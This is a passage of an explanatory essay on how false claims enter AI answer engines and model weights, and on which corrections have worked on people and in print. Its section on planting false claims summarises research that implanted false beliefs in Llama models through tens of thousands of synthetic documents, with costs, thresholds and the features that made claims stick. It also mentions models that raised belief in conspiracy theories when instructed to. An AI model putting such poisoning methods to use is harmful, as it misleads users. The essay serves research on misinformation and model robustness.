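These figures suggest that an answer engine could be about as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right. They don't predict what a typical user will come to believe, because ordinary answer engines aren't instructed to promote conspiracy theories.

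### What if the AI isn't sure?

A chatbot can also mislead people by expressing doubt. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13.

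In one study, researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, while ChatGPT's had no significant effect. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by nearly 13 points. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points. People may have read phrases like "it is possible" as mild support.

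The finding about uncertainty comes from only two false headlines, so the effect could easily be larger or smaller with others. The comparison with human fact-checks is also a poor test of whether people trust humans more. Human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed, so people may simply have benefited from better information.

With legends, the risk is that an answer engine will neither confirm nor deny the story. Chatbots often answered questions about the Kennedy assassination this way. The company that built the engine may see such an answer as cautious, but it may leave readers more inclined to believe the story than no answer would.

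### Do people pass the answers on?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people repeat an AI's answer to others, or what they change when they do. The closest evidence comes from the last study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to a model. They also rated how likely they would be to share it.

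After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect on sharing. Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points, but willingness to share a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say publicly because sharing false stories can harm their reputation.

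This would limit the spread of some falsehoods that people learn from an AI. The effect may not apply to a hot spring or a good ghost story, which people aren't embarrassed to mention. The posts were hypothetical, for ethical reasons, and the study didn't examine whether people would credit the AI or copy its wording.

In the travel stories, the tourists in Jurilovca told the mayor that their information came from ChatGPT, and the pair in Peru showed a local guide the description they had been given. The mayor and the guide could then judge the source. When someone repeats an answer without mentioning the AI, the listener can't do this.

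Researchers could measure these changes with a transmission chain, in which each person retells a story to the next, if the first person got the legend from a real chatbot. They could record when people stop mentioning the AI, whether they drop its caveats before that, and whether they add local details missing from its answer.

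## How does a false claim settle in a model's weights?

A false claim gets into a model's weights through many small adjustments during training, and it can stay there after every page that carried it has disappeared. The weights usually hold no record of where the claim came from, whereas a person who repeats a chatbot's story may at least remember where they heard it.

### From text to answer

The training program adjusts the weights slightly for each word in the training text, making that word more likely after the words before it. One page changes the weights very little. But if thousands of pages complete "the electric toaster was invented by" with the same name, the adjustments add up, and the model gives that name without looking anything up.

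Some arithmetic shows what happens when pages disagree. Let $q$ be the share of pages that call a legend true, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to "true". Training tries to reduce the average penalty per page:

$$-q \ln p - (1-q) \ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$. If 70 of 100 pages support the legend, training therefore pushes the model towards a probability of 70%. But a product that always gives the likeliest answer will then confirm the legend every time, so a modest majority in the training text becomes unanimity in the answers. (Real models don't copy frequencies this neatly, and companies train them further to be accurate.)

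A model's weights don't record which page a claim came from, because each page adjusts numbers that countless other pages also adjust. On Wikipedia, a citation sits beside the claim it supports, so an editor can check it or delete both. A model can still name a source when asked, but it produces the name by predicting likely words, the same way it produces claims and ghost references.

### How much does repetition matter?

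In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) compared models' answers about facts, such as who owns Bell Labs, with the number of training documents that contained both the subject and each possible answer. They used four open models because their training text is public. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion weights.

The models did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had appeared with the subject more often than the right answer had. For example, one of its wrong answers was that Google owned Bell Labs. Google and Bell Labs appeared together in 5,167 documents, while Bell Labs and its real owner, Nokia, appeared together in 1,744. Larger models made fewer errors, but the pattern remained.

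The share rose to 95% for the rarest facts, but that figure is less impressive than it looks, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will have appeared with it more often. The counts also include any document that contains both words, whatever it says about them. Few of those 5,167 documents can have claimed that Google owned Bell Labs, so the model seems to have learned an association between the two names. Zhang, Li and Wu similarly concluded in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) that models tend to learn which words occur together instead of the factual relation between them.

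Debunking a false claim could strengthen it in a model. A page explaining that Alan MacMasters did not invent the toaster still puts his name next to the word "toaster". Its effect would depend on how well the model learns the "not".

A true claim has some advantage even when a false one appears equally often in the training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested models on training text in which each problem appeared exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The models still tended to favour the correct answer, probably because one rule covers all the correct answers, whereas a model has to memorise each random error separately. The advantage shrank when the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn. It offers little protection against most hoaxes, because the errors in a good legend aren't random, and no rule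 favours 1989 over 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W.

### Does it matter who made the claim?

Training text might also teach a model which sources to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with code names for famous people. Each definition consisted of a tag made of random letters, a code name and a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The training text also included questions and answers about the code names. Definitions with one tag always fitted those answers, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a code name defined as Socrates with the second tag would come with answers that were false of Socrates.

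The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new code names better when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, though nothing in the second round of training rewarded it. However, when asked directly whom a code name stood for, the model did better still on definitions with a new tag. Simple trust in the reliable tag doesn't account for this result, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

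They also checked whether the model kept a record of the tag. They used a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity as it answered questions about a code name, which tag had come with the definition. The classifier failed, but it succeeded when the definitions put the code name before the tag. Models learn to predict what comes next, so a name can call up the words that followed it in training much more easily than the words that came before it.

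A source can therefore affect how firmly a model learns a claim without leaving a trace that the model can use later. If real text works the same way, "according to a joke website, Cwmbran holds the record" would leave less trace of its source than "Cwmbran, according to a joke website, holds the record". But this result comes from random letters in a small artificial dataset, and real publications are never right or wrong all the time.

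### Planting a false claim on purpose

The most thorough study of how firmly a model can hold a falsehood is Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and measured what they call belief depth, meaning how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. The claims fell into four classes:

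| Class | Example of a planted claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
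| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared three ways of planting a claim. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and they used whichever worked best. For knowledge editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about a subject. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treated the claim as true, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained the model further on the mix. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

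**Generality.** The first test was whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. One planted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. After prompting or finetuning, the model used planted claims in tasks like these, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Knowledge editing mostly failed, but it was at a disadvantage because the editing method, AlphaEdit, is built to swap one short answer for another, and the planted claims were whole stories.

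Next, the researchers tested whether the false claims held up when the model was challenged. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. Claims introduced by prompting often did not survive these challenges, but claims introduced by finetuning mostly did, except for some of the egregious ones.

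In one case, the documents stated that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, by 52% to 48%. In fact, about 59% voted against it. When the models were warned that they might have learned something false, the prompted model gave the real result, but the finetuned model repeated the invented one. Asked to find the mistake in its own answer, the finetuned model raised a minor point about whether a court had blocked a later ban. In the debate, it defended the invented result with details about rural turnout from the same documents. The opponent attacked the story's logic but never brought up the official count, which would have been a harder challenge.

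More time to reason didn't help much either. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Sometimes its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F.

**Internal representation.** The last test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. For most claims, the probes labelled the planted version true and the real fact false. They did the same for claims given only in the prompt, which the model abandoned when challenged, so passing this test alone is weak evidence that a claim has settled in the weights.

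A stricter probe tested for any difference between planted falsehoods and truths in a smaller Llama model. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. It may have detected the others by their style, because the generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

### What made a claim stick?

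Two of the findings bear directly on legends. The documents' credibility hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the claims took hold equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened the effect somewhat on a few tests. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim plainly helped most. Making them look realistic helped much less, even when the originals still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

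This need not contradict the experiment with the tags, because the random tags predicted perfectly which definitions would prove right, while the name of a famous university on a page is a much weaker guide. Sources do affect a model's answer when the text is in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting statements and found that they preferred those from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media. Simply repeating the less credible statement could reverse the preference, so repetition can outweigh a source's reputation in retrieved pages too.

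Planted claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, training the model repeatedly on a small set worked about as well as using many different documents. Paraphrases of a single text taught the model to answer direct questions, but it used the claim in indirect reasoning much more when the documents came in many forms. The MacMasters story had that variety, since newspapers, museums and a school all repeated it. A legend might have too much variety, because its versions disagree about the town and the year, and the model would then learn the shared plot more firmly than any local detail.

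Plausible false claims held better than absurd ones. The best predictor of how well a claim held was the probability the unmodified model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

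People and models may favor different versions of a legend. Heath's students were more willing to pass on a strongly disgusting version than a mild one, even though they found it less plausible. A model trained equally on both should learn the mild one more strongly, because it is more plausible. The training text doesn't contradict most legends in either version, because it contains no other account of what did or didn't happen to a friend of a friend.

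Warning labels did surprisingly little to stop the model from learning false claims. Each document began with a label stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had almost no effect on its belief in the others, even when a longer label listed the false parts. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. The label prevented learning altogether only in training conversations that also instructed the model to pretend.

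The jokes in the bixonimania preprints, including a line admitting that the paper is made up, may not stop a model from learning to treat the disease as real. A labelled hoax denies its claim in one sentence and asserts it for several hundred words, whereas a debunking argues against the claim throughout.

### Is a hoax on the web learned in the same way?

In these experiments, half of the new training text concerned one claim, every document on it agreed, and it was the last thing the model learned. A real hoax appears in a handful of pages among a vast number about other subjects, sometimes with its own debunking close behind. The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore not a threshold for real hoaxes. The advantage of consistent and plausible claims is more likely to apply outside the experiments, though nobody has shown that it does.

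Such concentrated training also has side effects. Without precautions, the finetuned models mentioned the planted subject in answers that had little to do with it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River. A version finetuned on a single false claim was worse than the original at telling real things from invented ones. It may therefore accept falsehoods more readily than a model whose training data mentioned a hoax only in passing.

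### A phrase that means nothing

"Vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique but doesn't describe a real one, got into models by accident. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two mistakes. When two papers from the 1950s were scanned, the software read straight across the gap between the printed columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English text of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real and common technique.

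A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022. According to Retraction Watch (2025), that paper matched a Telegram advertisement offering authorship for sale, and investigators came to treat the phrase as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research. The publisher retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

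Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl, based on what is known about the models' training text. Osmanovic Thunström had the same web archive in mind when she planted her fake disease.

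The test is good evidence that the phrase is in the weights, but weaker evidence that models put it into the 22 papers. Prompting a model with a snippet of the original is close to asking it to recite the text, and a scientist asking for help with a methods section would give no such cue. Two of the papers predate GPT-3, and the dot explains why so many of the authors were Iranian. Alexander Magazinov, one of the investigators, suspects that a model produced the phrase for one paper and that a network of fraudsters then copied it into others. That could explain the phrase's rise in the 2020s, but so could fraudsters copying from the earlier papers without a model's help.

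If frequency decides what a model learns, such a rare phrase probably survived because it had no competition. Bell Labs appears in thousands of documents with dozens of other companies, but hardly anything else ever followed those lines of a 1950s paper. The weights can have something like a data void of their own, where the only thing to learn is a single error.

### What happens when models train on models?

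Fraudulent papers and marketing blogs written with AI can end up in the next model's training text. Companies also deliberately train on AI-generated text, partly because good human writing is running short. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the supply of high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues with showing that rare events in the original data disappear first and that the damage is irreversible.

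A simple calculation explains why. Suppose a claim appears on a share $c$ of pages, and a model that has learned this share perfectly writes $N$ new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the claim is

$$(1-c)^N$$

If a claim appears on one page in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 pages, the chance that none of them contains the claim is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those pages, the claim is lost, and no later model in the line can recover it. A claim on one page in ten has practically no chance of vanishing in the same step. Unlike a chain of retellings, which loses details from one story, this process loses whole subjects.

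The calculation also suggests a remedy, which is to train the next model on the original pages as well as the new ones. The rare claim then can't disappear, although it may make up a smaller share of the total. Research broadly supports this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, but that a high enough proportion of real data keeps them stable.

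Researchers disagree about whether real data prevents collapse or only postpones it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), which is mainly about image generators, describes some studies in which errors levelled off as generated data accumulated alongside the real data, and others in which researchers argue that this only delays the decline. One theoretical result in *Context Collapse* is that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model whose errors have levelled off has also stopped improving, which one researcher may call stability and another collapse.

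Developers clean their data, add hidden marks to generated text to recognise it later, and filter what their models produce. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, prove that such methods work under some conditions and fail under others. They add that some developers rely on "blissful ignorance". Models have kept improving while the web has filled with their output, so a general breakdown hasn't happened. But models could still be losing obscure material with little change in their average scores.

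Model collapse removes rare claims, whether or not they are true. It would eventually erase an obscure hoax such as Mustelodon, along with the page that exposed it. The result is worse when a false story is popular and its correction is obscure. If 100 pages in 1,000 tell the story and one refutes it, the story is almost certain to reach the next model, but the refutation has a 37% chance of being lost.

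## Which corrections have worked on people and in print?

Popular stories were outlasting their corrections long before language models existed. In *A Neglected Anniversary*, the well-known journalist H. L. Mencken (1917) gave readers of the New York Evening Mail a history of the bathtub that he had made up as light relief during the war. He claimed that a merchant called Adam Thompson had installed America's first bathtub in Cincinnati on 20 December 1842, that doctors condemned the new device and Boston banned bathing except on medical advice, and that bathtubs became respectable only when President Millard Fillmore put one in the White House.

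Readers wrote to Mencken to corroborate his invented history of the bathtub. Chiropractors cited the doctors' supposed opposition to bathtubs as evidence that doctors were stupid, while doctors used the story to show how far public hygiene had come. Mencken confessed in the Chicago Tribune on 23 May 1926. By then, according to FEE, an American economics foundation, newspapers had printed the hoax hundreds of times.

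Mencken's confession didn't stop the story from spreading. President Harry Truman later used parts of it in a speech on public health, and in 1949 Mencken complained that he still came across it nearly every month. The history magazine American Heritage also reprinted it from another publication. About twenty readers wrote in to point out the mistake, as the magazine admits in *A Tale Of A Tub*.

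Mencken thought people "instinctively" disliked the truth. A duller explanation is that the confession appeared eight years late in a newspaper in another city, and most people who met the story afterwards probably never saw it. It also put nothing in the story's place. Mencken had remarked in the hoax that hardly anyone had written about the history of bathtubs. If he was right about that, he had filled a data void, and his confession emptied it again. (He is not an ideal witness to his own success, since he named none of the learned journals that he said had fallen for it.)

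### A correction that was itself a legend

Many people know that spinach isn't an especially good source of iron, and some can explain why people thought it was. A nineteenth-century chemist supposedly misplaced a decimal point, which made the iron figure ten times too high. German chemists found the mistake in the 1930s, but by then the cartoon sailor Popeye was already eating spinach for strength.

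The criminologist Mike Sutton told this story in a talk in December 2009 as an example of the harm bad data can do, and then looked for a source to cite. He could trace the story no further back than a humorous 1981 article in the British Medical Journal (Sutton, 2010, *SPINACH, IRON and POPEYE*). Its author, Terence Hamblin, had given no source and couldn't remember one. Sutton found no misplaced decimal point. He also read the original comic strips, in which Popeye explains that he eats spinach for its vitamin A.

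"Academic Urban Legends", a paper by Ole Bjørn Rekdal, examines the case. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's summary (2014), the debunking has as many errors and unsupported statements as the belief it was meant to correct, and the names of the German chemists change from one version to the next. People often told the story to show why researchers should check their sources, and one article that repeated it was about false data spreading through inadequate citation.

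Sutton later had to correct his own correction. He had concluded that Hamblin invented the story of the decimal error, but withdrew the charge after finding versions from the 1970s, according to *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2016). A blog post, *The wrong old narrative*, suggests that Arnold Bender, who wrote those versions, had misremembered a real decimal error from 1939 in an article about dried peas and beans. This explanation fits the dates, but it is a guess about what Bender remembered.

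The better-supported account is that spinach contains a lot of iron but people can't absorb most of it, as chemists in Wisconsin had reported by 1935. Sutton cites American government figures that put 6.4 milligrams of iron in a serving of boiled spinach and 4.4 in a beef patty of similar weight. The decimal point is a more appealing story because it explains in one sentence how everybody came to be wrong. Experiments on memory suggest that a correction works better when it comes with an explanation like that, but they don't show that the explanation has to be true.

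### Why do people go on using a claim they know is false?

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The standard way to study it uses a story about a warehouse fire. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made the story well known in a 1994 article, after describing an earlier version in a 1993 conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*.

In its second experiment, 81 students read a series of short reports on the investigation. For three of the four groups, an early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders stored carelessly in a closet. One of these groups never saw a correction. Another later read that the closet had been empty. The third read the same correction and also that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which pointed to arson. The fourth group read about the rags but never about the paint and gas. Everyone then answered questions such as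 "What could have caused the explosions?", and a coder counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

| What the group read | Answers relying on the paint and gas (average) |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 |

The first and last groups differed by 2.22 answers. The denial alone reduced that difference by 0.18, or about 8%, while the denial with another cause reduced it by 1.72, or about 77%. Forgetting can't explain why the denial alone had so little effect, because 95% of the students who read only the denial remembered it.

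The usual explanation is that people understand an event as a chain of causes. If the closet was empty, the explosions and toxic fumes no longer have a cause, so people asked to explain them fall back on the paint and gas. The rags give people another cause to use. Another of Johnson and Seifert's experiments supports this. When the paint and gas were for sale in a shop across the street, 80% of students remembered them, but few used them to explain the fire. This suggests that people reason from a claim they remember only if it also helps explain what happened.

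An immediate correction worked no better than a delayed one in *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992). Students read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which said that paint and gas were stored there. Those who read the denial in the very next report relied on the paint and gas to explain the fire as much as those who read it six reports later.

These experiments had only about 20 students per group, and the count may exaggerate what people believed. A student who has to say what caused an explosion may mention gas because they have no better idea. When students in the shop experiment were asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% blamed the paint and gas. Later studies are also more favorable to plain denials. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (2022) reports that corrections typically reduce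 people's reliance on a falsehood, though often not to the level of people who never heard it. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence for false claims about somebody's character, possibly because such claims often don't explain anything else in the experiment.

Someone who learns that Alan MacMasters didn't invent the toaster still doesn't know who did. The AI conversations that lowered belief in conspiracy theories may have depended so heavily on facts partly because facts can fill this kind of gap with another account of what happened.

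### Can a correction make things worse?

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some corrections strengthened the beliefs they were meant to weaken. In their best-known case, conservatives who read a correction believed more firmly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The finding, which became known as the backfire effect, was alarming because it implied that fact-checkers might be doing harm.

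Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. By the time Poynter (2016) covered their work, they had tested 36 topics on 8,100 people. Only the correction of the Iraq claim backfired, and it stopped doing so when they worded it more simply. In the full study, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), they tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no backfire, even though they had picked the kinds of polarised issues where it seemed most likely. Corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

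Reminding people of a false claim can help them remember the correction, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025). Repetition does make claims seem truer, so there was also a worry that repeating a myth to deny it would make it more familiar and therefore more believable. But several studies have failed to find that corrections backfire in this way, according to the same paper.

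So backfire is probably rare, and fear of it is a poor reason not to publish a correction. This is consistent with the warehouse experiments, because a correction can move belief in the right direction and still leave people using part of the falsehood. Wood and Porter also showed their participants the correction, while most people who believed the story of Adam Thompson's bathtub never saw one.

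Belief in the backfire effect has been hard to correct. In March 2026, Hayes and Morris still wrote in *Are Baby Rattlesnakes More Dangerous than Adults?* that refutations "often inadvertently strengthen misconceptions".

### Correcting what is already in print

Journals correct the record by retracting papers, but a retraction changes only the paper itself. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction and found that only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction came out, but that can hardly account for all these omissions.

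Published criticism can do even worse, because people sometimes cite it as support for the claim it criticises. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined three articles criticising the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them. Of 613 later articles that cited these critiques, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited a critique as if it supported the effect. Many of the writers had presumably not read the critiques they cited.

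Letrud and Hernes suggest that the critiques may have helped to spread the idea. Their numbers can't show that, because researchers who accepted a critique would probably stop mentioning the effect, and so wouldn't be counted. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that these researchers could be the majority. But the next researcher to search the literature will find the 468 articles and no record of those who dropped the idea.

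An error that has been copied many times is hard to correct, even when nobody disputes the correction. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an unsupported estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that had not been peer reviewed. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, 13 other academic documents and 37 popular media items. Correcting the 1987 publication would not change any of these 126 copies. Other papers had cited the 76 articles a total of 4,125 times, though not necessarily for the lichen figure.

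Deleting a hoax from Wikipedia does not remove the copies elsewhere. Someone who reads a copy and looks the subject up on Wikipedia will find no article, which could mean the subject is invented or just obscure. An article explaining the hoax would make clear that the subject was invented.

### How newspapers got baby rattlesnakes right

Adult rattlesnakes have far more venom than babies and inject more when they bite, but many Americans believe that a baby is more dangerous because it can't control its venom and injects all of it. Hayes and Morris searched newspaper archives from 1900 to 2025 and found 130 stories that compared baby and adult rattlesnakes. The table shows how many got it right.

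| Period | California | Elsewhere in North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1969 | 57% of 7 | 78% of 18 |
| 1970–1999 | 0% of 13 | 67% of 9 |
| 2000–2014 | 19% of 26 | 32% of 25 |
| 2015–2025 | 77% of 13 | 79% of 19 |

One likely reason for the recovery is that reporters changed their sources. All 16 stories that cited a university professor were right, compared with seven of the 15 that cited health professionals and none of the six that cited police or fire officers. The share of stories citing a professor rose from 6% in 2000–2014 to 31% afterwards. Reporters were also writing more articles about rattlesnakes in general and fewer about local bites, and the general articles had always been more accurate.

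The correction also offered a replacement claim, "Adults have more venom," which is as short as the myth and answers the same question. Hayes and Morris recommend that experts emphasise it in interviews, but they didn't test whether it helped the correction succeed. Their surveys of students and emergency workers date from 2007–2009, so nobody knows whether the public has changed its mind along with the newspapers.

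One of those surveys shows why a correction needs to be easy to find. A lecturer read the facts to her biology students, who refused to believe them until they searched online, confirmed that Hayes was an expert, and found other scientific sites with the same information. They could just as easily have found the myth, which Wikipedia's article on rattlesnakes repeated from 2005 to 2010. Many other web pages that repeated it are still online.

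### A prediction about corrections

The rattlesnake correction gave people something to say instead of the myth, appeared in the newspapers that had been spreading it, and was easy to find later. Mencken's confession did almost none of this. A few cases can't establish a rule, and controlled experiments support only the value of a replacement. Still, the cases suggest that with AI systems, a correction should last longer if it supplies another answer, reaches the places that repeated the claim, and stays easy to find. A denial that offers no other answer and appears only on the page where the claim began should do little.

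Researchers could test this by inventing harmless claims and putting each on ten pages in a closed collection that an AI system searches. They would correct some claims only on the first page and others on all ten. In each group, half the claims would get a bare denial and half a full alternative account. The researchers would then ask the system some questions about the claims directly and others that only rely on them, like the warehouse questions. Removing some corrections later would show whether they need to stay findable. The prediction would be wrong if a denial on one page worked as well and lasted as long as the fuller corrections.

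Replacing a falsehood with a true account may matter for a different reason in a model. People seem to fall back on a falsehood because their understanding of an event has a gap. A model may not need a coherent story in the same way, but it usually has to answer the question, and "MacMasters did not invent the toaster" doesn't supply another name. An invented disease such as bixonimania is harder to replace because there is no true version of it. The best substitute is probably the story of the experiment, which explains what the word refers to and why people may have seen it in a medical journal.

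## How can a false claim be removed from an AI system for good?

No single repair removes a false claim from web pages, a model's weights and the next model's training text. The table lists repairs from shallowest to deepest, with approximate times.

| Repair | Who can make it | How soon it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or delete the source page | The page's owner | When the search index updates | Copies stay online |
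| Publish a fact-check | Anyone, ideally a trusted publisher | Days for search, months for weights | The engine doesn't connect it with the question |
| Change which pages rank highest | The search company | Days or weeks | There is no better page to rank |
| Block or rewrite the answer | The company running the product | Hours or days | Another wording gets past the block |
| Edit the weights, or make the model unlearn | Whoever holds the weights | Hours, plus testing | Related answers don't change, or unrelated ones get worse |
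| Train on corrective documents | Whoever holds the weights | Days or weeks | The model gives the right answer but can't use it |
| Filter the next model's training text | The developer | Months | Nobody has identified the hoax yet |

### Correcting the source

Ben Black corrected his roundabout story within hours and Ray deleted the pizza post, but copies of both survived. Deleting a page can be worse than correcting it. Suppose one site invents a claim and four others copy it. If the first site deletes its page, all the remaining pages repeat the claim. If it explains the mistake instead, one page in five contradicts the claim, and an engine that reads several pages may detect the conflict.

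Even when an engine cites the corrected page, parts of its answer may come from elsewhere. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Google responded that the summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

A model trained on a paper before its retraction has no information about the retraction unless it searches or is trained on newer text. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious criticism, repeating each request so that it ran 30 times. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or the known errors, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores.

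The researchers then asked the model whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true, and it answered yes about two thirds of the time. Journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism, so some of the claims may be correct and the figure isn't an error rate. The model is also old, and a product with web search could find the retraction notices. Still, retracting the medical article that cited bixonimania probably didn't change the weights of models that had already trained on it.

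### Do chatbots improve after a fact-check?

Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about fake images, mislabelled videos and false claims, before and after publishing its articles about them. On 28 August, the charity published a list of more than 20 mistakes the systems had made before its articles came out. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

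Of the six mistakes listed from after publication, five repeated an earlier error. Grok still accepted the human chain, and two versions of Gemini still presented a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real. The sixth was a new error about an old subject. Grok had wrongly claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass", and after the fact-check it denied that he was the mayor.

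Gemini 3.1 Pro made a different kind of mistake about a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. The footage was real but falsely captioned, and the chatbot called it AI-generated before and after the fact-check. Someone who believed that answer would have distrusted the caption, but only because they thought the footage was fake.

The shorter list is encouraging, but the fact-checks may not fully explain it. Other publishers often expose the same fakes, and chatbots' answers can change from one day to the next. A stronger test would delay the fact-checks for some randomly chosen claims and, during the delay, compare chatbots' answers about those claims with their answers about the rest.

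A single fact-check can help a lot if the engine finds it. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR about cases where the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised it for him. An ordinary search in English would probably have missed it.

A fact-check can also change a model's weights if it is in the training data. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that this may greatly improve models' answers. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* likewise reports that even a single fact-check could move a model from hedging to clearly rejecting a false claim.

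That study's rejection rates (93% with a fact-check, 76% without and 81% overall) imply that only about three in ten of its 63 fabrications had been fact-checked, so the 93% is based on about 20 stories at most. Researchers could test the effect more directly by comparing two versions of a model with search turned off, one trained before a set of fact-checks appeared and one trained after. If the fact-checks matter, the newer version should improve more on those stories than on similar ones that nobody checked.

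### Ranking pages and blocking answers

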